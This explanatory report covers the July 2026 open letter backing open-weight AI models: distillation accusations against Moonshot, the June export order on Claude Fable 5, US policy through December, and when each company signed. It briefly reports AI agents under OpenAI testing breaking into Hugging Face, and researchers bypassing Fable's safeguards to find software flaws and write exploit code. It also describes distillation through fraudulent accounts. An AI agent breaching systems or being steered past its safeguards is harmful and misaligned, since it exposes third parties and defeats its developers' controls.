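# Who signed the July 2026 open-weight AI letter and who stayed out

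## Open-weight models and the dispute of July 2026

In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter published on 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations asked the US government not to restrict AI models that anyone can download. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed soon afterwards, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, never did. The letter came at the end of a week in which a White House official accused a Chinese company of copying Anthropic's best public model, the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions, and reporters learned that officials were again considering a ban on Chinese models.

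### Weights and who holds them

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model can do. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves. The file for Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the dispute, is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

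An open-weight model is one whose developer has put its weights up for download. The developer may still keep the training data and code private and attach conditions to the use of the weights, so the term is narrower than "open source", though officials and journalists often use the two interchangeably. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. In the summer of 2026, the leading frontier models (the most capable at a given time) from OpenAI and Anthropic were closed.

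Closed developers charge for access, either by subscription or by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. They use these charges to recover the substantial cost of building the models, as Shepard (2026) explained in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in July, according to the launch-day report on K3 from Fortune (2026).

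A developer that publishes its weights gives up part of that control over price, since other companies can run the same file and sell access to it, but the developer can still earn money. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, charges $15 per million output tokens for access to its own copy of K3. Its financial adviser put its recurring revenue at more than $200 million a year. The licence protects some of this income by requiring a business that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the business and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months. When the weights came out, Willison found seven companies already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price.

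Nobody can recall weights after their release, because the copies on other people's machines keep working. The letter's signatories conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Developers of closed models can cut off a customer, withdraw a model or add a filter overnight. Many of their protections against misuse are separate from the weights. Anthropic, for instance, runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the traffic to and from the main model and block what looks dangerous. Someone running downloaded weights on their own computers can leave such a filter out. The permanence of a release also appeals to customers, because a company that has downloaded a model keeps it even if the developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or receives a government order.

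### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a company wants a small, cheap model that sorts customer complaints by subject. It sends 50,000 old complaints to a large model, stores the answers, and trains the small model to give the same answers. The small model gains some of the large one's skill, though the company never had the large model's weights.

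In textbook distillation, the small model learns from each answer and from the probabilities behind it (90% "billing", 8% "delivery"), which carry more information than the answer alone. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) describes this version. Outsiders who buy access to a closed model usually see only the text, so their version is closer to the one TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) describes, in which they ask the model millions of questions and use the responses as training data.

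Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The American developer Thinking Machines also used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model, which it released on 15 July, the day before K3 appeared.

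The closed developers object to competitors distilling their models without permission. In the February post, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, against its terms of service. It argued that models built this way were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The US government took up the complaint in April. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad, according to a cable seen by Reuters (2026).

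### The order of 12 June

Before the government turned to Chinese open-weight models, it moved quickly against an American closed one. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

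The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller explanation on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. This account comes largely from Anthropic, though Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the easing of controls and the two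 weeks of joint work.

The order had nothing to do with open weights, but it made the prospect of sudden restrictions concrete. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the signatories' worry about a ban or limits on open models was reasonable given what had happened to Fable. The order worked because one company held the weights and could turn the model off. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a government can't shut it down through one company and must go after those who use or host it.

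### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, made it the largest downloadable model in the world, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The evaluator Arena ranked it above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. In general text, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

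Moonshot itself was more modest, admitting a noticeable gap in user experience between K3 and the two leading American models in its announcement, quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. K3 was also not yet open-weight. Moonshot had promised the weights for 27 July, so for the first eleven days developers could use the model only as a service and could not inspect or modify it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out this limit at the launch. The letter and the whole argument in Washington before it fell within those eleven days.

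The first report that a ban was under discussion came on 20 July. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, parts of the administration had tried several times in 2025 to stop Americans from using Chinese models. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off US access to their models without a licence, and had circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains. The White House had considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped all of these efforts. Some of those officials had since left, and K3 revived the idea.

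It is unclear how close the government came to a ban. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered Axios's questions, and one of its sources expected the government to act more slowly, through procurement rules, the threat of the Entity List, and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* judged an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the model files. Milder measures would still have affected American businesses. Cursor, which sells programming tools, had used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gave an earlier Kimi model some of its simpler work.

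According to a Fortune (2026) newsletter of 28 July, the stated reasons for a ban were to prevent a crippling cyberattack and to keep the American lead. Security fears were already high because, that same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, where Moonshot and many other developers publish their weights. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, saw a commercial motive and wrote on X that the leading closed developers wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

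On 23 July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint test of K3's cyberattack skills. They found it significantly less capable than other frontier models, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted. This weakened the security case against K3, but it does not settle the case for restricting Chinese models in general, since a later model may do better and its weights would be just as hard to withdraw.

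### The accusation against Moonshot

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke first, saying in a television interview on 21 July that the administration supported open-source models but not the theft of intellectual property, and that it could impose sanctions on companies that stole it. He claimed that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk. A watermark here is a hidden pattern that a developer plants in its model's output and that may show up in another model trained on that output. In a post on X the same week, he mentioned the Entity List as well as sanctions, and wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP." Meanwhile, Beijing was considering its own limits on foreign access to Chinese models, Semafor reported in *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026).

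Kratsios made the specific charge the next day in a post on X, quoted by Reuters, saying the administration had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of its K3 model". He said Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch quickly between ways of accessing American models and so avoid detection. He also accused the company of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). But he defended "legitimate AI distillation" as a vital part of open innovation. The administration was thus trying to separate covert, large-scale copying, which it would punish, from open-weight development, which it said it supported.

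Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence. It is unclear whether Moonshot formally denied the charge. TechRadar wrote that it had, while SiliconANGLE reported on 23 July that the company had not commented. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, did reply publicly. He noted that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (by his dating), and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, an item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, made the same objection seriously.

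The timing makes it very unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable, but Moonshot could still have used some of Fable's answers to improve a model it had largely built already. Fable had also been public from 9 to 12 June, five weeks before K3's launch, and a developer can add another model's outputs late in training without starting again. Kratsios's wording covers that possibility too. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI had a different reason for doubt. He argued that if training on a stronger model's answers were enough, everyone could easily catch up with K3 by using K3's own data, and that has not happened.

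China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common practice in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September, Anthropic reported that over ten days Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, shown the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot declined to comment, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Both accusers compete with Moonshot. Anthropic's September account, if right, makes the July charge more believable. But most of the requests it describes went to Anthropic's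 Opus models, and it does not show that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable.

### The letter appears

None of this was resolved when Nvidia published the letter on Friday 24 July, as a three-page document with 25 signatories, including Nvidia and Microsoft. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot, but its request that policymakers avoid "premature restrictions on open models" came four days after the report of a possible ban and three days before K3's weights were due. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, shared it on X. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had joined X the month before, made the letter the subject of his first post. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reproduced the post, in which he wrote, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models."

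## What the letter asks for and what a signature shows

Huang's line about needing both kinds of model fairly summarizes the letter, whose signatories never ask anyone to stop building closed ones. The text Nvidia published begins with the programmers who shared their code in the 1980s, when the prevailing belief was that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of it. Shared code now supports most of the internet, and the US military relies on it too. The signatories argue that the US faces a similar choice over AI, and that its leadership will depend less on any single frontier model than on how widely factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms use the technology. That standard suited the moment, since K3 had just raised the awkward question of which country had the best model.

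### Access, competition and control

The first argument for open weights is cost. A start-up or a university can build on an advanced model without training one itself or paying frontier prices for every task. A hospital that wants to sort appointment requests, for example, has little need for the most capable model. But this is an argument for cheap models in general, and closed developers sell those too, often distilled from their own larger ones.

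Open weights increase competition when several companies can sell the same model and undercut each other. The signatories expect this competition to spread from model developers to the companies that supply chips, cloud computing and applications. K3 was at first only weak evidence that open weights lead to undercutting, since most hosts matched Moonshot's price. A model whose licence put fewer conditions on large hosts would be a better test.

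The argument about control is stronger, because it depends on the customer holding the model file. Organisations want to keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work, and avoid dependence on one provider. Businesses that had built on Fable lost it for more than two weeks in June, and a downloaded model would have kept working. But few businesses own machines that can run a model as large as K3, so most would rent it from a hosting company. They would still have a supplier, but they could change suppliers without changing models.

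### The risks and the argument from safety

The signatories concede that nobody can take back released weights, but argue that prohibition is still the wrong response. They reason that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. A closed developer can also provide that access, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to chosen partners for this purpose. But the developer then chooses which defenders get access, and a frontier developer is unlikely to choose a small hospital's security team. Both that team and the people attacking the hospital can download an open model.

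The signatories also claim that openness makes the models themselves safer. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many researchers can examine a model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories again compare open models to open-source software, but the comparison holds only in part. Programmers can read source code to see what it does, but researchers only partly understand what a model's billions of weights do. When software maintainers fix a flaw, most users install the fix. The developer of an open model can also publish a safer version, but an attacker who prefers the old one can keep using it. The signatories write only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay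 available*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected both the claim about safeguards and the claim about defenders.

Much of the practical disagreement is about the signatories' request in this passage for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for evidence of harm is workable for a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw, but much riskier for an open model. Early government action can also go wrong, as with the June order, which by Anthropic's account removed Fable but left the same ability available in weaker models.

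Cyberattack is the only misuse the signatories discuss in detail. Their argument about defenders works best there, because a company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it. They do not mention biological weapons. Giving defenders an equally capable model would help less against these weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

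### The passage on distillation

Willison thought the support for distillation was the only surprising part of the letter. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique for improving and evaluating models, and part of a tradition of learning from existing technology. They also say that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns, and that the remedy should be narrow.

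Kratsios had drawn much the same line two days earlier. Legitimate distillation is hard to tell from illegitimate distillation, and the signatories offer no test. They don't specify whether breaking a developer's terms of service is enough to make distillation unlawful, or whether it takes fraud, such as the fake accounts in Anthropic's February complaint. A company could agree to this passage whether it trains on other developers' models or is trying to stop the practice.

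### Requests and omissions

The requests to policymakers take up only a few sentences near the end:

- expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers;
- invest in shared training assets, meaning datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models;
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas;
- deal with unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", without sweeping limits on distillation.

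The letter also has a vaguer line about applications and "sovereign use" of AI. The signatories name no bill, agency or sum of money, and do not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. They take no position on chip exports or on whether the government should check models for dangerous abilities before release.

The letter never names China, as Tom's Hardware noticed the day it came out, so its central request can be read two ways. "Open models" could mean models from any country, in which case the request would seem to apply to a ban on the Chinese model Kimi. But the title and most of the argument concern American leadership, so a signatory could later support limits on Chinese models and claim that it had only defended American ones.

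The letter also binds nobody. Its signatories do not promise to release an open-weight model, keep an existing one available, or oppose any particular measure.

### What Washington did from August to December

The government held back from banning Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

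That account links the retreat to pressure from the industry without singling out the letter. It mentions the 24 July post by Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and the private messages, phone calls and video conferences through which executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta built their case. Huang met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump the following week, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). An hour with the president may well have had more influence than the signatures.

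The administration also had its own reasons to wait. In June, before K3 and the letter, it was already holding off on adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing. An interagency panel had approved the additions, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials expected no hard measures before then. Axios found that officials who were worried about innovation had stopped several similar plans in 2025, when there was no letter.

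*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was moving towards narrower limits on what the government itself could use. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from ten named Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

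The Senate text would also cover models substantially derived from the prohibited ones through further training, merging or distillation. Neither measure was law when Zhou wrote. If either passes, an American company that builds on Kimi could still sell to private customers but might lose the government as a customer. The Senate wording could be hard to apply in some cases. For example, Thinking Machines used a Kimi model for some of its early training data, and it is unclear whether that makes Inkling "substantially derived" from a Chinese model.

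The government's plan for reviewing new models fits the signatories' third request best. An executive order in June called for a voluntary system under which developers would show the government their most advanced models before release. Officials previewed the plan to the industry on 4 August, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described its contents. The review can last 30 days, during which the developer must store the model securely, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. The plan covers only closed models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open ones after release.

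No report ties that exclusion to the letter. Forlini noted that the framework was already near completion on 28 July, four days after the letter appeared. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings about the framework. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested another motive, saying the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said in the same article that a system based on voluntary cooperation was never going to be the right tool for K3. Oddly, the exclusion exempts developers that publish their weights from a review that other developers face, even though only the others can withdraw their models.

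It may not last either. Mitchell reported that officials told the industry they were considering adding open models later. Outsiders had little chance to judge the terms because the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), senators had asked in August for a public account of how the government decides to restrict a frontier model.

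The federal government was working on targeted remedies for unlawful extraction well before the signatories requested them. In April the White House promised to share information with developers, help them detect extraction and look for ways to hold the culprits responsible, as Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported. The same week, according to O'Brien, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify foreign actors who extract key features of closed American models and punish them with measures including sanctions.

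From August, companies did more of this work than the government. In October, Anthropic introduced defences that it said cut the amount of Claude's reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou wrote that David Sacks, the outside adviser to the White House, suggested such defences could reduce the need for the government to step in. Such defences seem to have had some effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Z.AI who said safeguards against distillation were part of the reason its next flagship model was late.

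The two requests for public investment got the least visible response. In August the White House published a national security strategy for science and technology that listed 15 critical areas, including AI. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the strategy's 24 pages mention neither open weights nor open-source software development. The strategy's lists are not meant to be complete, and the White House still had to produce a separate plan for AI, so the omission is weak evidence of hostility. But it does not suggest that the signatories had made open weights a priority for the White House.

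The government acted most firmly on chips, where the signatories had asked only for computing power for start-ups and researchers. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres need a licence for advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted servers in one of the five, Thailand. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years.

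The rule is aimed at future models. It doesn't restrict models themselves, so anyone who has K3 can keep using it. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, people familiar with the company told The Business Times. This fits Khawam's argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. So by December the government had largely left open models alone while making it harder for Chinese companies to build new ones. Signatories that wanted a steady supply of cheap Chinese models had less reason to be content with that than those that wanted American open models to win.

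### How much a signature reveals

The letter was easy for a company to sign, because signing committed it to nothing and it could interpret the main request in the way that suited it. How strongly a signature indicates support therefore depends on how many companies would have signed without much conviction.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 of 200 firms are committed to open weights and would support them even at some sacrifice, while the other 100 are reluctant. A committed firm signs with probability 0.95, and a reluctant one signs on the first day with probability 0.2. The list then has 95 committed firms and 20 reluctant ones, so a signature raises the chance that a firm is committed from 50% to about 83%.

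Now suppose that reporters start naming the absentees, customers ask questions, and competitors sign. If this pressure raises the reluctant firms' probability of signing to 0.8, the list has 95 committed firms and 80 reluctant ones. A signature then raises the chance that a firm is committed to only about 54%, barely higher than if we didn't know whether it had signed.

| Invented chance that a reluctant firm signs | Chance that a signer is committed | Chance that a non-signer is committed |
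|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 20% |

The last column assumes that every firm had the chance to sign, which makes a missing name look damning. That assumption is doubtful on the first day, because a company can join a list before publication only if the organisers ask it. Suppose they had asked 40 of the 100 committed firms and 40 of the 100 reluctant ones. Then 38 committed and 8 reluctant firms would sign, and a firm that signed would still have about an 83% chance of being committed. But 62 committed and 92 reluctant firms would be missing, so an absent firm would have about a 40% chance of being committed, not far below the 50% for all 200 firms.

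The organisers may also have asked friendly firms first. If they had invited 80 of the committed firms and only 20 of the reluctant ones, committed firms would make up 95% of the first list. The extra confidence would then come from the organisers' judgement of whom to invite, which an outsider can't check. Not having been asked is a much weaker explanation for a firm that stayed out after the list had opened and the press had noticed.

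A company can oppose a ban on other people's open models and have no intention of publishing its own. The word "committed" does not distinguish such a company from one that plans to publish open models, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the letter.

### Four checks on a signature

A company's products come first because they show what it would gain if open models spread. Chips, for instance, may sell better when models become cheaper, which would make them what economists call a complement of models. Forlini argued that everyone speaking against a ban had a business interest in preventing it. For example, Replit sells programming tools built on other companies' models, and its president told her that Chinese models could apply some welcome "price pressure". A company with such an interest can still sign sincerely, but it would probably have signed regardless of its views on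 safety or American leadership, and its support may last only as long as the interest does.

The second check is which weights the company has released, how close they were to its best model at the time, and on what terms it released them. This is better evidence than a signature because publishing a strong model gives up some control over price. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose 60% of committed firms have published the weights of one of their strongest models, against 5% of reluctant firms. Of the 175 firms that signed under pressure, 57 committed firms and 4 reluctant ones would have published such weights. Knowing that a signer had done so would raise the chance that it is committed from 54% to 93%. The check does not work for investors, or for companies like Replit that do not currently make their own models.

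The third check is what a company tells governments. A formal submission or testimony is usually more specific than an open letter, and officials may act on it. Private lobbying may matter more but is harder to establish. OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic did not, but according to The Decoder's summary, both were pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. If so, a reader going by signatures alone would have misjudged how far apart the two companies were. The underlying report relies on current and former officials in government and industry, some of whom may have taken sides in the dispute, so a public filing deserves more weight where one exists.

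The last check is what the company did after signing, such as publishing new weights, withdrawing old ones, or supporting a bill that would restrict open weights. A large model takes months to build, so a release in August probably reflects a decision made before the letter, and a company that published nothing by December may not have finished its model. A change of policy is stronger evidence, particularly if it costs the company money.

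## When each company's name was added

When each company signed matters because a signature reveals less once reporters have started naming absentees. Neither published version of the letter dates the signatures, and news reports disagree about who signed. OpenAI's name appeared within a day of publication and Google's within two. The reports that leave them out describe the list before their names appeared.

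### The PDF and the web page

The 24 July copy of Nvidia's PDF ended with 25 names in alphabetical order. Microsoft posted the same text on its website, followed by the signatories' names and logos. The two lists matched at first. *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, said at 16:15 UTC on 24 July that the letter had just appeared on Microsoft's website with 25 names underneath.

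Microsoft then kept adding names to its page, while the PDF in circulation still listed the original 25. This explains most of the contradictory coverage. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) came out on the evening of 24 July in the US and linked to the PDF, so readers who checked the signatories there would have found only the original list.

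Nvidia may have replaced its PDF. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article asked for a correction because OpenAI was now on the list, and linked to Nvidia's PDF as proof, though the reader may have pasted the wrong link.

Microsoft's page can mislead in the opposite direction, because it still has the date 24 July above a list of names that were mostly added later. Some reports also conflated the two dates. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) that 32 organisations, including OpenAI, made the appeal on Friday 24 July. Neither that number nor the 25 in Tom's Hardware is a miscount, because each matches a genuine version of the list.

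### From 25 names to 273

The most useful early counts come from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Its *OpenAI加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至35家* (2026) reported 35 names on the list on 25 July, and its *AI开源公开信签署企业增至50家，包含谷歌、AMD等* (2026) reported 50 the next morning. The times below are publication times, converted from Beijing time for the Chinese outlets, so the list may have reached each size somewhat earlier.

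| Published (UTC) | Names | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July, 16:15 | 25 | 虎嗅网 |
| 25 July, 09:03 | 32 | Xinhua |
| 25 July, 10:50 | 35 | IT之家 |
| 26 July, 03:05 | 50 | IT之家 |
| 2 August | 235 | Willison |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Microsoft |

Two of these counts may have been out of date when they were published. Xinhua's article is datelined San Francisco, 24 July, but came out at 2 a.m. on 25 July, San Francisco time. Willison posted his count of 235 in a summary he had first written for a newsletter. The counts are therefore not good evidence that dozens of organisations rushed to sign on the last day.

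The list may not have grown from 32 names to 35. IT之家 noticed that three of the 35 names (Nous Research, OpenClaw and Prime Intellect) did not yet have a logo at the foot of the page, so Xinhua may have reached its figure of 32 by counting logos.

Even an exact count of signatories overstates how many decided independently to sign. 虎嗅网 pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the 2025 founding of the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group among the first 25 signatories. Both investors also signed in their own names.

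Nvidia published the letter with 25 names, and the copy on Microsoft's page now has 273, including all of the original 25. The other 248, about nine in ten, were added later, most of them after the first Sunday morning in Beijing, when IT之家 counted 50 names. The final total is therefore a poor measure of how much support the organisers had when they published. Most of these organisations could see when they signed that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google already had.

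Microsoft then stopped adding signatories, according to its contact page for the letter, but it offers to keep interested organisations in mind for future initiatives. A company that decided later in August to support the letter could not have signed it. Anthropic had about ten days to sign, and from the first afternoon reporters were noting its absence.

### OpenAI

Several reporters noticed on the first day that OpenAI was missing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reported this at 17:51 UTC on 24 July, and Tom's Hardware did so at 18:31. The earliest report to count OpenAI as a signatory is 吴 (2026), *美国多家科技企业联合声明支持开放权重模型*, from Xinhua's Chinese service. It is timestamped 14:04 on 25 July, which is 06:04 UTC if, as seems very likely, Xinhua was using Beijing time.

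OpenAI's name seems to have been added between 16:15 and 06:04, a window of almost fourteen hours. 16:15 is the safer starting point because 虎嗅网's writer had gone through the names on Microsoft's own page. Starting from the Tom's Hardware article at 18:31 would shorten the window to eleven and a half hours, but Tom's Hardware may have been reading the PDF, in which case its article shows only that OpenAI was not in that file.

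OpenAI joined soon after the letter was published. X gives every post a number that encodes the time of posting, and the number of Huang's post, reproduced in AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), corresponds to 13:18 UTC. OpenAI was on the list less than seventeen hours later, at 11 p.m. on Friday 24 July in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* says OpenAI joined over the weekend, which could also be right, because it was already Saturday on the East Coast.

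The Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经 reported that OpenAI had not signed and then, within ten hours, that it had. At 03:17 UTC on 25 July, 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默*, asked why OpenAI and Anthropic were silent and argued that OpenAI's refusal to sign exposed its wish to protect its business. At 13:01 UTC, 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨OpenAI签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信* (2026) announced in its headline that OpenAI had signed. 吕 may well have been right about the list at the time of writing, but the explanation was poor because it treated a name missing on the first evening as a refusal.

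Others drew similar conclusions. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* presented the letter as the rest of the industry siding against the leading closed developers. Tom's Hardware said in a subheading that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model, which was wrong once OpenAI had signed. Its article still omitted OpenAI in August. Lichtenberg's article in Fortune had also left OpenAI out, but on 28 July Forlini explained there that Microsoft's version of the letter had a longer list of signatories.

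TechRadar reported on 25 July that OpenAI had joined after Huang's post without commenting officially, and its headline described the signing as "quiet". That is fair in the sense that neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced its signature. But Microsoft's page was public, and according to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 24 July that he was "glad to see" the support for open weights, before his company's name was on the letter.

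### Google, Amazon and Cohere

Google's date is easier to establish because the reporters who noted its absence had evidently seen the longer list. On 25 July, TechRadar listed OpenAI as a signatory but said Google was missing, which it could not have learned from the original PDF. On 26 July, IT之家 listed Google as a newcomer, along with the chipmaker AMD, Cloudflare, Block and Ollama, and separated them from names such as OpenAI that had appeared in its earlier coverage.

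If IT之家 was right both times, Google's name was added to the letter between 10:50 UTC on 25 July and 03:05 UTC on 26 July, or between about 4 a.m. and 8 p.m. on Saturday in California. Axios's description of a company joining over the weekend therefore fits Google better than OpenAI. The 24 July reports that Google had not signed were correct at the time, as was TechRadar's, but they are not evidence that Google stayed out.

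Amazon's name took longer to appear. It was missing from the 50 names on 26 July and from press accounts on 27 July, but it was on the list by 28 July. IT之家 relayed Forbes's explanation that Amazon and Anthropic had both stayed away for commercial reasons, as Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor. The investment may have delayed Amazon's signature but did not prevent it.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, was also missing from the first list but had joined by 25 July. It was among the earliest additions, before Google and well before Amazon.

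### SpaceX, xAI and the other lists

The final list includes SpaceX but not xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Some reports mistakenly treated xAI as having stayed out.

SpaceX also signed late. The Next Web noted on 24 July that the company had not signed, even though Musk had shared Huang's post with the comment "This has my full support." Musk, like Altman, expressed support before his company signed. SpaceX was on the list when Microsoft closed it, but the date it was added is much less certain than the dates for OpenAI and Google.

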